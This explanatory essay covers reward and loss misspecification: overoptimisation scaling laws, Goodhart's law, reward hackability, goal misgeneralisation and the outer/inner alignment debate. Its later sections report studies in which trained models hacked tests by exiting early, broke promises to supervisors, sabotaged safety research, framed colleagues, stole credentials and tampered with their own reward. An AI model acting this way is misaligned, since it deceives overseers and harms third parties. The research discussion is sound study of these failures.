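- **Wrong weights:** the reward covers both goals but penalises acceleration too lightly, so cars emit too much carbon.
- **Wrong concept:** the reward measures congestion by average speed instead of journey time.
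- **Wrong scope:** the city monitors speeds only on highways, which pushes congestion onto local streets.

The ways a reward can be misspecified correspond to the choices of penalty, target variable and case weights behind any training objective. For example, a reward whose scope is too narrow gives no weight to the cases outside it.

Average speed can be a poor substitute for journey time because it can rise even when one car never arrives. Suppose that nine cars are on a highway and a tenth is waiting to join, all with 40 km to go. If the tenth car joins, everyone slows to 80 km/h and arrives in 30 minutes. If it stays on the ramp, the other nine drive at 100 km/h, and the average speed of the ten cars rises to 90 km/h. Pan and colleagues saw this behaviour in a traffic simulator, where policies with small neural networks let the car merge, while policies with larger networks stopped it.

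They tested nine wrong rewards in simulations of traffic, a pandemic, blood-glucose control and an Atari game, mainly by enlarging the policy's network.

| Type of error | Rewards tested | Lowered the true reward | Did so abruptly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong concept | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Wrong scope | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the abrupt cases, behaviour changed qualitatively at some network size and the true reward dropped sharply. Someone extrapolating from smaller networks would have had little warning. Nine rewards are too few to show which type of error is the most dangerous, and the number that show a drop depends on how hard one optimises. On the Atari game, a reward that gave too little weight to smooth movement is recorded as showing no drop, but longer training on it eventually lowered the true reward.

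Whether a reward is wrong depends on the user, as it does with a loss. In the glucose simulation of Pan and colleagues, the reward measures health risk, but the true reward is the expected cost to a patient with little money. Larger networks lowered the risk but used more insulin, which made treatment more expensive overall. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) later reversed the roles in glucose control, with health as the true goal and the cost of insulin as the misleading reward.

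### When the policy chooses what the reward scores

A policy changes the visit counts in the formula for J, whereas the time a repair firm quotes has no effect on which machines break down. A reward that is accurate in the states the old policy visited may therefore be inaccurate in those the new one visits. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that average speed is a reasonable guide to traffic flow among human drivers, who rarely stop indefinitely on a ramp. The reward failed in that situation, which its designers had little reason to check.

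This is an instance of Goodhart's law, an adage named after the economist Charles Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Choosing whatever scores highest favours options whose scores overstate their true value, as in the winner's curse.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example in which a language model has three possible answers to a prompt. The reward for each answer is 0.6 times the chance that it is truly acceptable plus 0.4 times a spurious feature, which stands for something raters liked that doesn't make an answer acceptable.

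| Answer | Starting probability | Truly acceptable | Spurious feature | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The reward correlates at 0.88 with true acceptability across the starting model's answers, so an engineer who checked it on those answers would find it a good guide. But the rare third answer has the highest reward and is the least acceptable.

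Under the RLHF objective, the best policy multiplies each starting probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales, so a smaller β lets the policy move further from the starting model. Gans shows that acceptability falls from 0.743 towards 0.4 as β approaches zero, but calculating it at intermediate values of β shows that it rises first.

| β | Average reward | True acceptability | Probability of answer 3 |
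|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.552 | 0.743 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 0.594 | 0.824 | 4% |
| 0.04 | 0.617 | 0.861 | 6% |
| 0.01 | 0.625 | 0.784 | 23% |
| 0.005 | 0.634 | 0.555 | 69% |
| Approaching 0 | 0.640 | 0.400 | 100% |

At first, training mostly moves probability from the second answer to the first, which is a real improvement. Once the second answer has almost no probability left, training can raise the reward further only by moving probability from the first answer to the third. The average reward rises at every step, so this change can't be detected from it.

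The policy that always gives the first answer has an acceptability of 0.9, so the loss gap for the reward alone is 0.5. Stopping at β = 0.04 gives an acceptability of 0.861 instead of 0.4, so the training gap is negative, as in the repair example.

Only 2% of the starting model's answers in this example are of the third kind. If the reward is itself a trained model, its training data may include few comparisons with such answers, and it may therefore score them inaccurately. This is a training gap for the reward model, because more comparisons would reduce the error. Running reinforcement learning for longer on the same reward would only make the policy reach the wrong answer more reliably, so the same error is a loss gap for the policy. An engineer who sees the policy fail therefore has to check which of the two training runs lacked data.

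### Over-optimisation curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human judges, who would have cost too much, and called its score the "gold" score. They trained smaller reward models to predict which answers the large model scored higher, then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. The gold score generally rose and then fell, while the score being optimised kept rising.

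They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. For best-of-n, the gold score closely followed

gold score = d × (u − v × d)

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model, and u and v are positive constants that depend on the reward model. For reinforcement learning, the last d becomes log d. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

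The best-of-n curve peaks at d = u/(2v) and returns to its starting level at twice that value, where the divergence is four times as large. The divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 2.5 for n = 32 and 10 for n = 60,000. If quality peaked at the best of 32 answers, picking the best of 60,000 would therefore be no better than taking the model's first answer.

Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. Penalising divergence acted like stopping early and did not improve the gold score at any given divergence, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

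Random noise in the reward explains part of the pattern. Suppose the reward is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with equal variance. An answer whose reward is 2 points above average is then, on average, only 1 point above average in quality. Choosing higher-scoring answers still improves quality, but on average quality rises only half as much as the reward. Noise of this kind can't make quality fall. As Gao and colleagues conclude, the decline needs another cause, such as errors concentrated on unusual answers, like the third answer in Gans's example.

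Later work found overoptimisation even without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods such as direct preference optimisation, using GPT-4's judgements to measure quality. The formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the divergence.

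Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given number of comparisons can support. In their theoretical model, the true rewards of different answers are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. They prove that no policy can gain more than

σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

where K is the divergence from the starting model, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit on data arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and reveal nothing about the rest. The best a policy can do is pick the highest of the relevant answers among those 2M, and the highest of N draws from a bell curve grows only like √(2 log N).

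Adding comparisons therefore has sharply diminishing returns. Increasing their number from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%. In this theory, divergence beyond log(pM) brings no benefit, and doubling the comparisons raises that limit by only about 0.7.

Aouad and colleagues tested how the peak gold score depends on the amount of data, M, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest reward model, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak score, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, so these data can't distinguish between the two logarithmic forms. √(log M) fit significantly better than log M for the two larger reward models when the labels were noiseless.

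The theory explains why gains stop but not why they reverse. To show that a policy can nearly reach the limit, Aouad and colleagues use an ideal reward that equals the expected true reward given all the comparisons. An answer gets an average score if the comparisons contain no information about it, so optimising this reward, however hard, never lowers the true reward on average. The average true reward can fall only if the reward model scores some answers higher than the evidence supports.

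All these curves also rely on a model in place of people. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work. Laidlaw and colleagues used the same kind of model in their chatbot experiment and found that enough optimisation could exploit it as well.

### When a wrong reward is safe to optimise

The true reward is usually unavailable, so engineers use a proxy and would like to know how close it has to be. Skalse and colleagues set the strictest standard, calling two rewards hackable if some change of policy raises J under one and lowers it under the other. They proved that if a system can choose among all policies, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value.

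This is because J is a weighted sum of visit counts, so policies with equal J lie on a flat surface in the space of visit counts. If the surfaces for two rewards meet at an angle, some small step from where they meet raises one J and lowers the other. This is impossible only if the surfaces are parallel, in which case the two rewards rank all policies in the same order or in opposite orders.

Suppose cleaning the kitchen is worth 2 to the owner instead of 3, while the robot's reward is still 1 for each room. If the robot always cleans a given room or never does, the reward never reverses the owner's ranking. If it can also act at random, a reversal is possible. Cleaning the attic every day and the bedroom one day in ten earns an average reward of 1.1, while cleaning only the kitchen earns 1, but the first is worth 1.15 to the owner and the second is worth 2.

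The theorem still holds if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal under one of the rewards. But it shows only that some harmful change exists, not that training will find it. Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is arguably too strict, because it also counts behaviour with a high true reward and a low proxy reward. Training on the proxy is unlikely to discover such behaviour, which they compare to a robot solving climate change while learning to wash dishes.

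An alternative is to require the reward to have a low average error. This works in the limit, but the error may have to be extremely small. If one answer has probability p and the reward overrates it by e, it adds only p × e² to the mean squared error. Suppose that true rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that a learned reward has a root-mean-square error of 0.01. It could still overrate a one-in-a-million answer by 10, and a policy that maximised the learned reward would give that answer every time. To rule out overrating such an answer by more than 0.1, the root-mean-square error would have to be below 0.0001. Individual long texts often have probabilities far below one in a million.

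Low error therefore guarantees low regret only if the policy doesn't move too far from the data. Laidlaw and colleagues turned this idea into a definition and a bound. They require the proxy to correlate with the true reward over the states and actions visited by a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. They call the proxy hackable if a policy that maximises it has a lower true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. Laidlaw's definition concerns the policy that training aims for, and it doesn't count a mediocre result as hacking.

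If the correlation is r, and we measure each gain in standard deviations under the base policy, their bound is

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the new policy's visits have moved from the base policy's. It is the ratio of each visit's probability under the new policy to its probability under the base policy, averaged over the new policy's visits, minus 1. It becomes very large when the new policy often does something that the base policy rarely did.

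In Gans's example, χ² is 0.88 at β = 0.04, and the bound guarantees an acceptability of at least 0.829; the actual value is 0.861. When the policy always gives the third answer, χ² is 49 and the bound guarantees only 0.370; the actual value is 0.4. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual penalty in RLHF, grows much less between the same two policies, from 0.55 to 3.9.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties based on both divergences, and compared penalising changes in the policy's actions with penalising changes in the states it visits. The difference matters when small changes add up. Giving slightly less insulin at every step barely changes the policy's actions, but can push the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The table shows true rewards, where higher is better.

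| | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, best penalty on actions | Proxy, best penalty on visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Same as actions | Not tested |

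Without a penalty, optimising the proxy was much worse than keeping the base policy. With a penalty on visits, optimising the proxy produced a real improvement in each of the first three environments, though it missed most of the possible improvement in the pandemic simulation. For the chatbot, which writes one answer per prompt, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent. The chi-squared version did slightly better there than the usual one, which scored 16.81.

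These figures are somewhat optimistic because they use the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which an engineer without access to the true reward could not identify. The theory gives a recommended strength, but calculating it requires the correlation r, which also depends on the true reward. An engineer could estimate r by having people carefully judge a sample of the base policy's behaviour. This is easier than specifying a correct reward for every situation, which is the approach's main practical advantage.

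### A correct reward that still narrows the answers

In mathematics and programming, engineers often train language models on a pass-or-fail reward from an automatic check. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* cites studies from 2025 and 2026 in which this training made models more accurate on a single attempt but less likely to find a solution at least once in many attempts. Sometimes the trained models did worse on that second measure than the starting model.

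Under a pass-or-fail reward alone, a model that always gives the same valid answer scores as well as one that gives many. Among policies that score equally, the divergence penalty is meant to favour the one that keeps all the valid answers in their original proportions, but a restricted policy family may not contain that policy.

The paper demonstrates this in a toy language with three tokens, 0, 1 and 2. Each text is three tokens long and is valid if its first and last tokens match, so 9 of the 27 possible texts are valid. The starting model writes a valid text about 35% of the time. The policy chooses each token based only on the one before it, so it cannot use the first token when choosing the last.

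| β | What the trained policy writes |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 000 in 37% of cases, with the rest spread over many texts |
| 0.2 | 000, 111 or 222 in 97% of cases |
| 0.1 | 000 in 97% of cases |
| 0.05 | 000 in 99.3% of cases |

The reward is correct throughout, and the policy ends up producing valid texts almost every time, but it stops producing eight of the nine valid texts. The paper attributes this collapse to the restricted family, which explains only part of it. To be valid every time, the policy must always follow a given middle token with the same last token, and the first token must match that last token. Each middle token therefore allows only one valid text, so the family can keep at most three of the nine.

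The further fall from three texts to one comes from an optimisation failure, not from the family. A policy that wrote 000, 111 and 222 in their original proportions would also always produce valid text, and it would score higher on the training objective than a policy that writes only 000 because it would be closer to the starting model. Gradient ascent failed to find it. The paper reports a similar failure in a family that did contain the ideal policy, and reports that starting from the solution for a moderate β substantially reduced that failure.

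Whether the collapse matters depends on the task. The same family contains a policy that covers the valid texts much better by one standard measure, but it writes a valid text only about 39% of the time. A programmer who needs one working solution would prefer the collapsed policy. A mathematician who plans to sample a thousand attempts at a hard problem would not, because the attempts could all repeat the same wrong idea. For the mathematician, a reward that only checks each answer separately has the wrong scope after all, because it leaves out part of the goal.

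Changing the measure of divergence can help a policy keep a variety of valid answers. The usual objective heavily penalises any probability on invalid answers but hardly penalises dropping valid ones. Reversing the direction of the Kullback–Leibler divergence penalises the policy for failing to cover valid answers. The paper cites two studies in which reversed or intermediate versions preserved more variety, and in one study single-attempt accuracy also improved.

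## Whether a loss has to describe the goal

Using the loss gap means judging a loss by its minimiser, the model that training would produce with unlimited data and a perfect optimiser. Real training runs don't reach the minimiser, and people use the trained model rather than the loss. Some AI safety researchers therefore argue that a loss need not describe the goal at all, and that engineers should judge it by the models it tends to produce. If they are right, a loss can be good to train on even if its minimiser is terrible.

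### Outer and inner alignment

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) divided the problem of getting a trained system to do what its designers intend into two parts: outer alignment, in which the training objective matches the designers' intent, and inner alignment, in which the trained system pursues that objective. The inner problem arises only for what they call a mesa-optimiser, a model that itself searches for outputs or plans that score well on some criterion. The repair firm's single number performs no search, so its failure is purely one of outer alignment.

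In one example, an agent learns to navigate mazes and earns a reward for reaching a door. Every door in training happens to be red, so an agent that heads for doors earns the same reward as one that heads for red things. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the second agent navigates as well as before but goes to the red objects instead of the door. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, and it can happen even when the reward is exactly right.

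People now use these terms in several ways. *Defining capability and alignment in gradient descent* (2020) notes a common definition under which inner alignment fails whenever a system's capabilities carry over to new situations but its objective does not. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, apply "inner misalignment" to any difference between the trained model and the best one for its objective. Hubinger has since given a stricter definition of outer alignment, which requires every model that is optimal for the loss, given perfect optimisation and unlimited data, to be aligned. Under this definition, a loss is wrong when its optimum is not what the designers want, regardless of how training reaches it.

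### The loss as a chisel

The best-known objection comes from the AI safety researcher Alex Turner, who points out in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem* (2022) that the loss affects a model only through the updates it makes to the weights. Turner compares the loss to a chisel, which does not have to look like the statue. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs might first give it a treat for lifting its front paws. The trainer does not want lifted paws for their own sake, but the treats move the dog's behaviour towards standing.

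In terms of regret, Turner claims that the training gap can be large and negative. For example, the repair firm's gradient descent started at 200 minutes and passed through 112, an excellent promise, on its way to 20. To benefit, the firm would have needed to know when to stop, which takes the same knowledge of the task that a better loss would have contained. The dog trainer can watch the dog and change the rule for treats, but an engineer can do the same only if bad behaviour is visible during training.

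Turner also argues against building a system that actually pursues its training objective. Suppose a grader scores plans by how many diamonds they seem likely to produce. A system that pursues high scores has a reason to look for plans that fool the grader, and a more capable system will find more of them. A system that cares about diamonds has no reason to look for these plans. Turner is 95% confident that any such objective can be gamed. Writing an objective that is safe to maximise, and then making a system maximise it, may therefore be harder than the original problem.

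Turner's main evidence comes from humans. The brain has reward circuits that shape what people learn to value, but a soldier who dives on a grenade to save friends is not maximising the activity of those circuits. To show that maximising that activity can be disastrous, Turner cites a 1986 case report of a woman with an electrode in her brain for chronic pain, who found the stimulation so pleasurable that she neglected her family and hygiene to keep pressing the button that triggered it. The reward system usually produces people with tolerable values even though its optimum is terrible.

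Turner treats this as modest evidence for the chisel view, about one bit, which would double its odds. Even that may be too much, because evolution had a very long time to adjust human reward circuits and brains to each other. The human case shows that a reward with a bad optimum can produce good values, but not that engineers could easily find such a reward.

### Four meanings of "loss"

Turner blames part of the confusion on the word "loss", which people use for four different things:

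- the physical computation that runs during training and changes the weights;
- the mathematical function that theorems describe;
- a statement of the designers' goal, as when someone calls a loss "aligned" with human values;
- something that a trained system cares about, as when someone claims that a model wants to minimise its loss.

For the repair firm, the physical loss is the code that calculates each gradient step, and the mathematical loss is the curve whose lowest point is at 20 minutes. Squared error is false as a statement of the firm's goal. The last meaning does not apply, because a single number has no preferences.

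The assumption that a trained model aims to minimise its loss often fails for large models too. Turner quotes the researcher Quintin Pope, who says that a user could easily prompt GPT-3, an early large language model that OpenAI trained to predict text, to pick out difficult examples for its own future training. If GPT-3's goal were to keep its prediction errors low, it would avoid those examples.

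Turner would keep the physical and mathematical meanings, stop describing a loss as a statement of a goal, and ask anyone who uses that last meaning to specify what the system cares about. The concept of loss misspecification is compatible with this advice, because its definition needs only a mathematical function, a model family and a task loss. One can calculate that the minimiser of squared error leads to one broken promise in ten without claiming that squared error states a goal.

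The objection is also weak for simple models. With a convex loss, plenty of data and few weights, training ends very close to the minimiser, so a bad minimiser means a bad model. Turner accepts something similar for chess, where engineers can reward winning and leave the rest to training because the rules define winning exactly and all the relevant information is on the board.

### Systems that search for high scores

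Some systems do search for high scores while people are using them. In best-of-n sampling, a reward model picks among the language model's answers, so the reward model's errors affect every choice, whatever the language model learned in training. Errors in estimated value likewise affect game-playing programs that look ahead for the moves with the highest estimates. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern has argued against Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

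Turner answers that engineers should avoid designs in which one part of a system tries to fool another. This advice is reasonable, but by giving it Turner concedes that the optimum of the score matters in such designs.

It may also be hard to follow. Hubinger and colleagues point out that ordinary training can produce a model that searches, even if nobody intended it, because searching works well for many tasks.

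### Selection pressure over a long run

A related reply is that training keeps whatever behaviour raises the score, and longer training makes such behaviour more likely to turn up. Working out what the grader rewards helps on almost every kind of task, whereas a habit suited to one kind helps only there. More capable models are better at working out what is rewarded. In the traffic simulations described earlier, only larger policy networks learned to raise the average speed by keeping a car off the highway.

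Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this reply in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using copies of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 saved from a run without safety training. They fine-tuned two versions of each copy, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. Each version then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, though it could not finish its task without that tool. The table shows how often each version broke the promise.

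| Saved copy | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

By late in training, the model's honesty depended heavily on what the documents claimed about the grader. This comparison used only two copies from one run, and both versions of the documents lowered the early copy's rate well below its usual level, perhaps by drawing attention to honesty. But a broader test of coding style, with more copies and 14 sets of tasks, showed a similar trend. That test showed little change when the documents set two authorities other than the grader against each other, so the later copies had not simply become more suggestible.

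These results weaken Turner's view that trained systems probably won't make reward their main aim, but they don't refute it. A model might follow the grader's preferences as a means to something else, and Højmark and colleagues deliberately count that as reward-seeking too. In either case, the supervisor gets a model that follows the grader's preferences rather than the intended goal.

### Whether every objective falls short

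Maier and colleagues argue that training doesn't deliver a model that satisfies its objective, though both sides might be tempted to assume it does. They attribute this to the three standard types of error, which are approximation, estimation and optimisation. They add that no formula can fully capture what people want, so the objective is always wrong as well.

In the cases studied in recent mathematical work on Goodhart's law, whether optimisation keeps helping depends mainly on whether extreme errors in the objective are rarer than extremes of true quality. Suppose that the quality of candidate models follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the objective overrates one model in a thousand by 10 points, regardless of its quality. Models that score above 2.5 have an average quality of 2.43. If the threshold rises to 4, the average falls to 0.13, because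 nearly all the models that pass are overrated.

Since nobody can tell in advance where quality will start to fall, Maier and colleagues conclude that developers of general-purpose AI need to limit optimisation. They suggest stopping early to leave a safety margin, or restricting the size of the model. Like Turner, they don't expect unlimited optimisation to produce a good model. But Turner concludes that the objective doesn't have to describe the goal correctly, while Maier and colleagues conclude that it never can, which makes it dangerous to optimise too far.

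Maier and colleagues' premise that every objective falls short is true but weak, because a model that misclassifies one image in a million fails to satisfy its objective, as does one that misclassifies half of them. Their conclusion depends on how large the errors are and how they are distributed. They call harmful over-optimisation a "plausible default", although they also argue that nobody can know the distribution this depends on.

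They also make a smaller mathematical mistake when they state that the optimisation error cannot be negative. A model whose training stops before it reaches the best fit to the sample can do better on the population than the best-fitting model, which is why early stopping can prevent overfitting. Their total error is still never negative, so their main argument still holds.

Engineers can also learn something about the breaking point by having people judge samples of a model's behaviour during training. Laidlaw and colleagues' bound guarantees an improvement for policies that stay close enough to a trusted one. Human judgements become less useful when a system can fool the judges, the case that most worries Maier and colleagues.

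### A correct reward and an undetermined goal

The best-known demonstration of goal misgeneralisation used the video game CoinRun. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark and colleagues, 2026) describes how Langosco and colleagues (2022) rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right rather than to seek the coin.

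A model with two weights can illustrate how this happens. Suppose that it predicts the reward at any spot by adding u if the coin is there and v if the spot is the right-hand end, and then heads for the spot with the higher prediction. In training the coin is always at the end and the reward is 1, so the squared error is

(u + v − 1)²

Any two weights u and v that add up to 1 give zero loss. Gradient descent changes u and v by equal amounts, so the difference between them stays constant.

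| Starting weights | Final weights | Loss | If the coin moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| u = 0.8, v = 0 | u = 0.9, v = 0.1 | 0 | Goes to the coin |
| u = 0, v = 0.8 | u = 0.1, v = 0.9 | 0 | Goes to the empty end |

Both runs use the same loss, data and model family, and both reach a minimum. Only the starting point determines which goal the model learns.

Changing the data makes the minimum unique, but a finite run may still not reach it. Suppose 1% of training examples come from levels where the coin has moved. Half of these show the coin, with a reward of 1, and half show the empty end, with a reward of 0. The only minimum is now u = 1 and v = 0. With a step size of 0.1, the run that starts from u = 0 and v = 0.8 reduces its loss from 0.048 to about 0.008 in ten steps, but the model doesn't predict a higher reward for the coin than for the empty end until step 588. An engineer watching the loss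 might easily stop long before then.

CoinRun therefore supports half of Turner's case, because the reward described the goal correctly on every training level but did not produce an agent with that goal. If the agent will face levels with the coin elsewhere, its regret is a training gap, because a policy that collects the coin has the highest reward over that wider population of levels. Unlike an ordinary training gap, it would not shrink with more training levels of the same kind.

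Hubinger and Turner come closest to agreeing on a case Turner describes, in which a person watches an agent in a maze through one-way glass and presses a reward button when it reaches a gold coin. A fake video could fool this person, but that does no harm if the agent comes to care about gold coins and not about faking videos. Turner reports that Hubinger broadly accepts this, but thinks that in practice the trainer would need more varied rewards to rule out an agent that also likes silver coins, and possibly to discourage deception.

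### The same hacks under different instructions

An experiment with language models kept a faulty reward fixed while varying the training prompt. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models on programming tasks that allowed reward hacking, or scoring highly without doing the task. Jose and Stastny (2026) recount in *Shallow Beliefs* that the models learned to cheat and then misbehaved in situations unrelated to programming, for instance by sabotaging safety research. When the training prompt described the cheating as acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, the models still cheated but the wider misbehaviour did not appear.

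Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model. They took 103 programming problems and altered the tests so that no honest solution could pass. The model could still pass by using tricks such as exiting before the tests ran, and they included hints about these in the prompt. In some runs they also told the model that passing the tests was the only goal and that hacking counted as aligned behaviour here. Afterwards they measured misbehaviour in other settings, such as a trading firm where the model could gain influence by framing a colleague for a legal violation.

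Models that learned to hack without the extra instruction became more misaligned, scoring between 0.25 and 0.36 on a combined scale across five runs. Models trained with the instruction scored about the same as models that had never learned to hack.

A defender of the optimum view can fairly reply that the instruction changed the programming task, since a reward for passing the tests is correct if the user wants only to pass them. But the reward never scored behaviour at a trading firm. A policy that hacks the tests and frames colleagues gets the same reward in training as one that only hacks the tests, so the optimum of the reward cannot explain why training produced one rather than the other. Turner's emphasis on how each update generalises fits this result better.

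The framing effect is not yet dependable. Jose and Stastny report that another replication, by Golechha and colleagues (2026), found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting in the models it tested. Jose and Stastny also tried to supply the framing in advance by fine-tuning the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws in training environments. The model then described hacking favourably, even when challenged. But after the same reinforcement learning, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than every run without the documents. They suggest that the documents strengthened an existing association between hacking and misbehaviour. Engineers can change how a model generalises without changing the reward, but they can't yet reliably predict the direction of the change.

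In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern in a larger model. They trained a model the size of Anthropic's Claude Opus on 80 production environments they knew were hackable. In simulated cybersecurity tests, it stole credentials and attacked outside companies' systems to obtain an answer key, and it was willing to tamper with its own reward function. Before this training, the model never made an unauthorised attack. Yet the trained model appeared aligned in tests without a clear grader, and the team found no evidence that it sabotaged research.

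This is close to the reward-seeking that Turner considered unlikely. It is also compatible with the chisel view, since the training had repeatedly reinforced whatever satisfied a grader. The two accounts differ more in their practical implications. If the optimum is what matters, engineers would first repair the 80 environments. On the chisel view, they might leave some flaws in place and change the prompts or the starting model instead. Repairing the environments is safer where possible, because it does not depend on predicting how cheating will generalise. According to the team, however, reward hacking is very hard to eliminate from large training runs.

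### How long a good starting point lasts

If the starting point matters, developers might protect a model by giving it good values before they expose it to a flawed reward. Khursheed, Morris and Roger tested this in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. They first trained it to follow a written constitution, with rules against causing harm and gaming evaluations, then rewarded it for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. The table shows how often each model gave a seriously harmful answer to new requests of this kind.

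| Model | After 60 steps | After 120 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 82% | About the same as the constitution-trained models |
| Constitution-trained | 60% | About the same as the original model |
| Constitution-trained, with the constitution still rewarded on some other prompts | Lower than 60% | 65% |

The original model had started at 8%. The constitution slowed the change, but by the end of training the reward had almost erased the difference. Here the optimum of the reward was a good guide to where behaviour was heading, as the argument from selection pressure predicts. The slowdown did not depend on the rule against harm, since a model trained on a constitution without that rule took about as long to change.

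The starting point had a more lasting effect on behaviour that the reward did not score. After the same training, the original model lied more often than before on a separate test of honesty, while the constitution-trained models hardly changed. In another experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded models for hacking programming tasks. The constitution-trained models learned to hack them but cheated less than the original model on short writing tasks with an exploitable grading rule.

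The minimiser of a loss therefore shows what unlimited optimisation would favour in the cases that the loss scores. The result of a finite run also depends on the data, the architecture and the starting point, which may fully determine the model's behaviour in cases that the loss never scores. Two models that behave alike may also have reached that behaviour differently. Before 92% of their harmful answers, the constitution-trained models argued in their reasoning that the rules did not apply, for example because a home-made blade was "just a small weapon". The original model did so before 34% of its harmful answers.

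## How to diagnose a wrong loss or model family

Engineers can see how badly a model performs, but not how much of its regret comes from each of the training gap, the loss gap and the family gap. To find out, they can change one part of the project at a time and see whether the model improves. They need a measure of performance that doesn't depend on the training loss, such as the repair firm's record of broken promises.

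### Changing one part at a time

| Change | Result | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Train for longer, or from other starting points | Training loss falls a lot | The optimiser stopped short |
| Add data of the same kind | Loss on new cases falls and the task improves | Too little data |
| Enlarge the model family | Loss on new cases falls and the task improves | The family was too small |
| Any of these three | Loss on new cases falls but the task gets no better, or gets worse | Wrong loss or wrong variable |
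| Change only the loss | The task improves | Wrong loss |
| Rank several models by the task measure | The order differs from their order by loss | The loss is a poor guide to these models |

Engineers seldom know the lowest training loss that a model family can reach, so they can't easily tell whether the optimiser has finished. But finding one member of the family with a lower training loss proves that it hasn't, as with the collapsed policy in the three-token language. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the optimiser has finished.

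The fourth row of the table describes the clearest sign of a wrong loss. For example, if the repair firm adds thousands of repairs to its unrepresentative sample of twenty, the average squared error on new repairs falls from 1,000 to 900, but the task risk rises from 8.5 to 9.0.

Changing the loss usually means training again, so a fair test needs a control model that gets the same extra training on the old loss. The GraphCast experiment included such a control, and the control's forecasts stayed blurred. If engineers try dozens of losses and keep the best, its measured performance will partly reflect luck, so they need test cases that weren't used to choose the loss for the final comparison.

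The last step is easy to skip, because a product can seem to work for years without it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Doctors see alerts one patient at a time, so they could not see these overall error rates. An evaluation like this shows that a model fails, but the other steps are needed to find out why.

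### When the parts interact

Changing one part at a time can mislead, because the benefit of one change may depend on the others. The table below gives the repair firm's task risk under two losses and three model families. The exact box on the booking form identifies every long repair. The imprecise box is ticked for a fifth of repairs, including all the long ones, but only half of the ticked repairs are long.

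| Model family | Squared error | 95% quantile loss |
|---|---|---|
| One number for all repairs | 9.0 | 4.5 |
| One number for each state of the exact box | 0 | 0 |
| One number for each state of the imprecise box | 5.0 | 0.5 |

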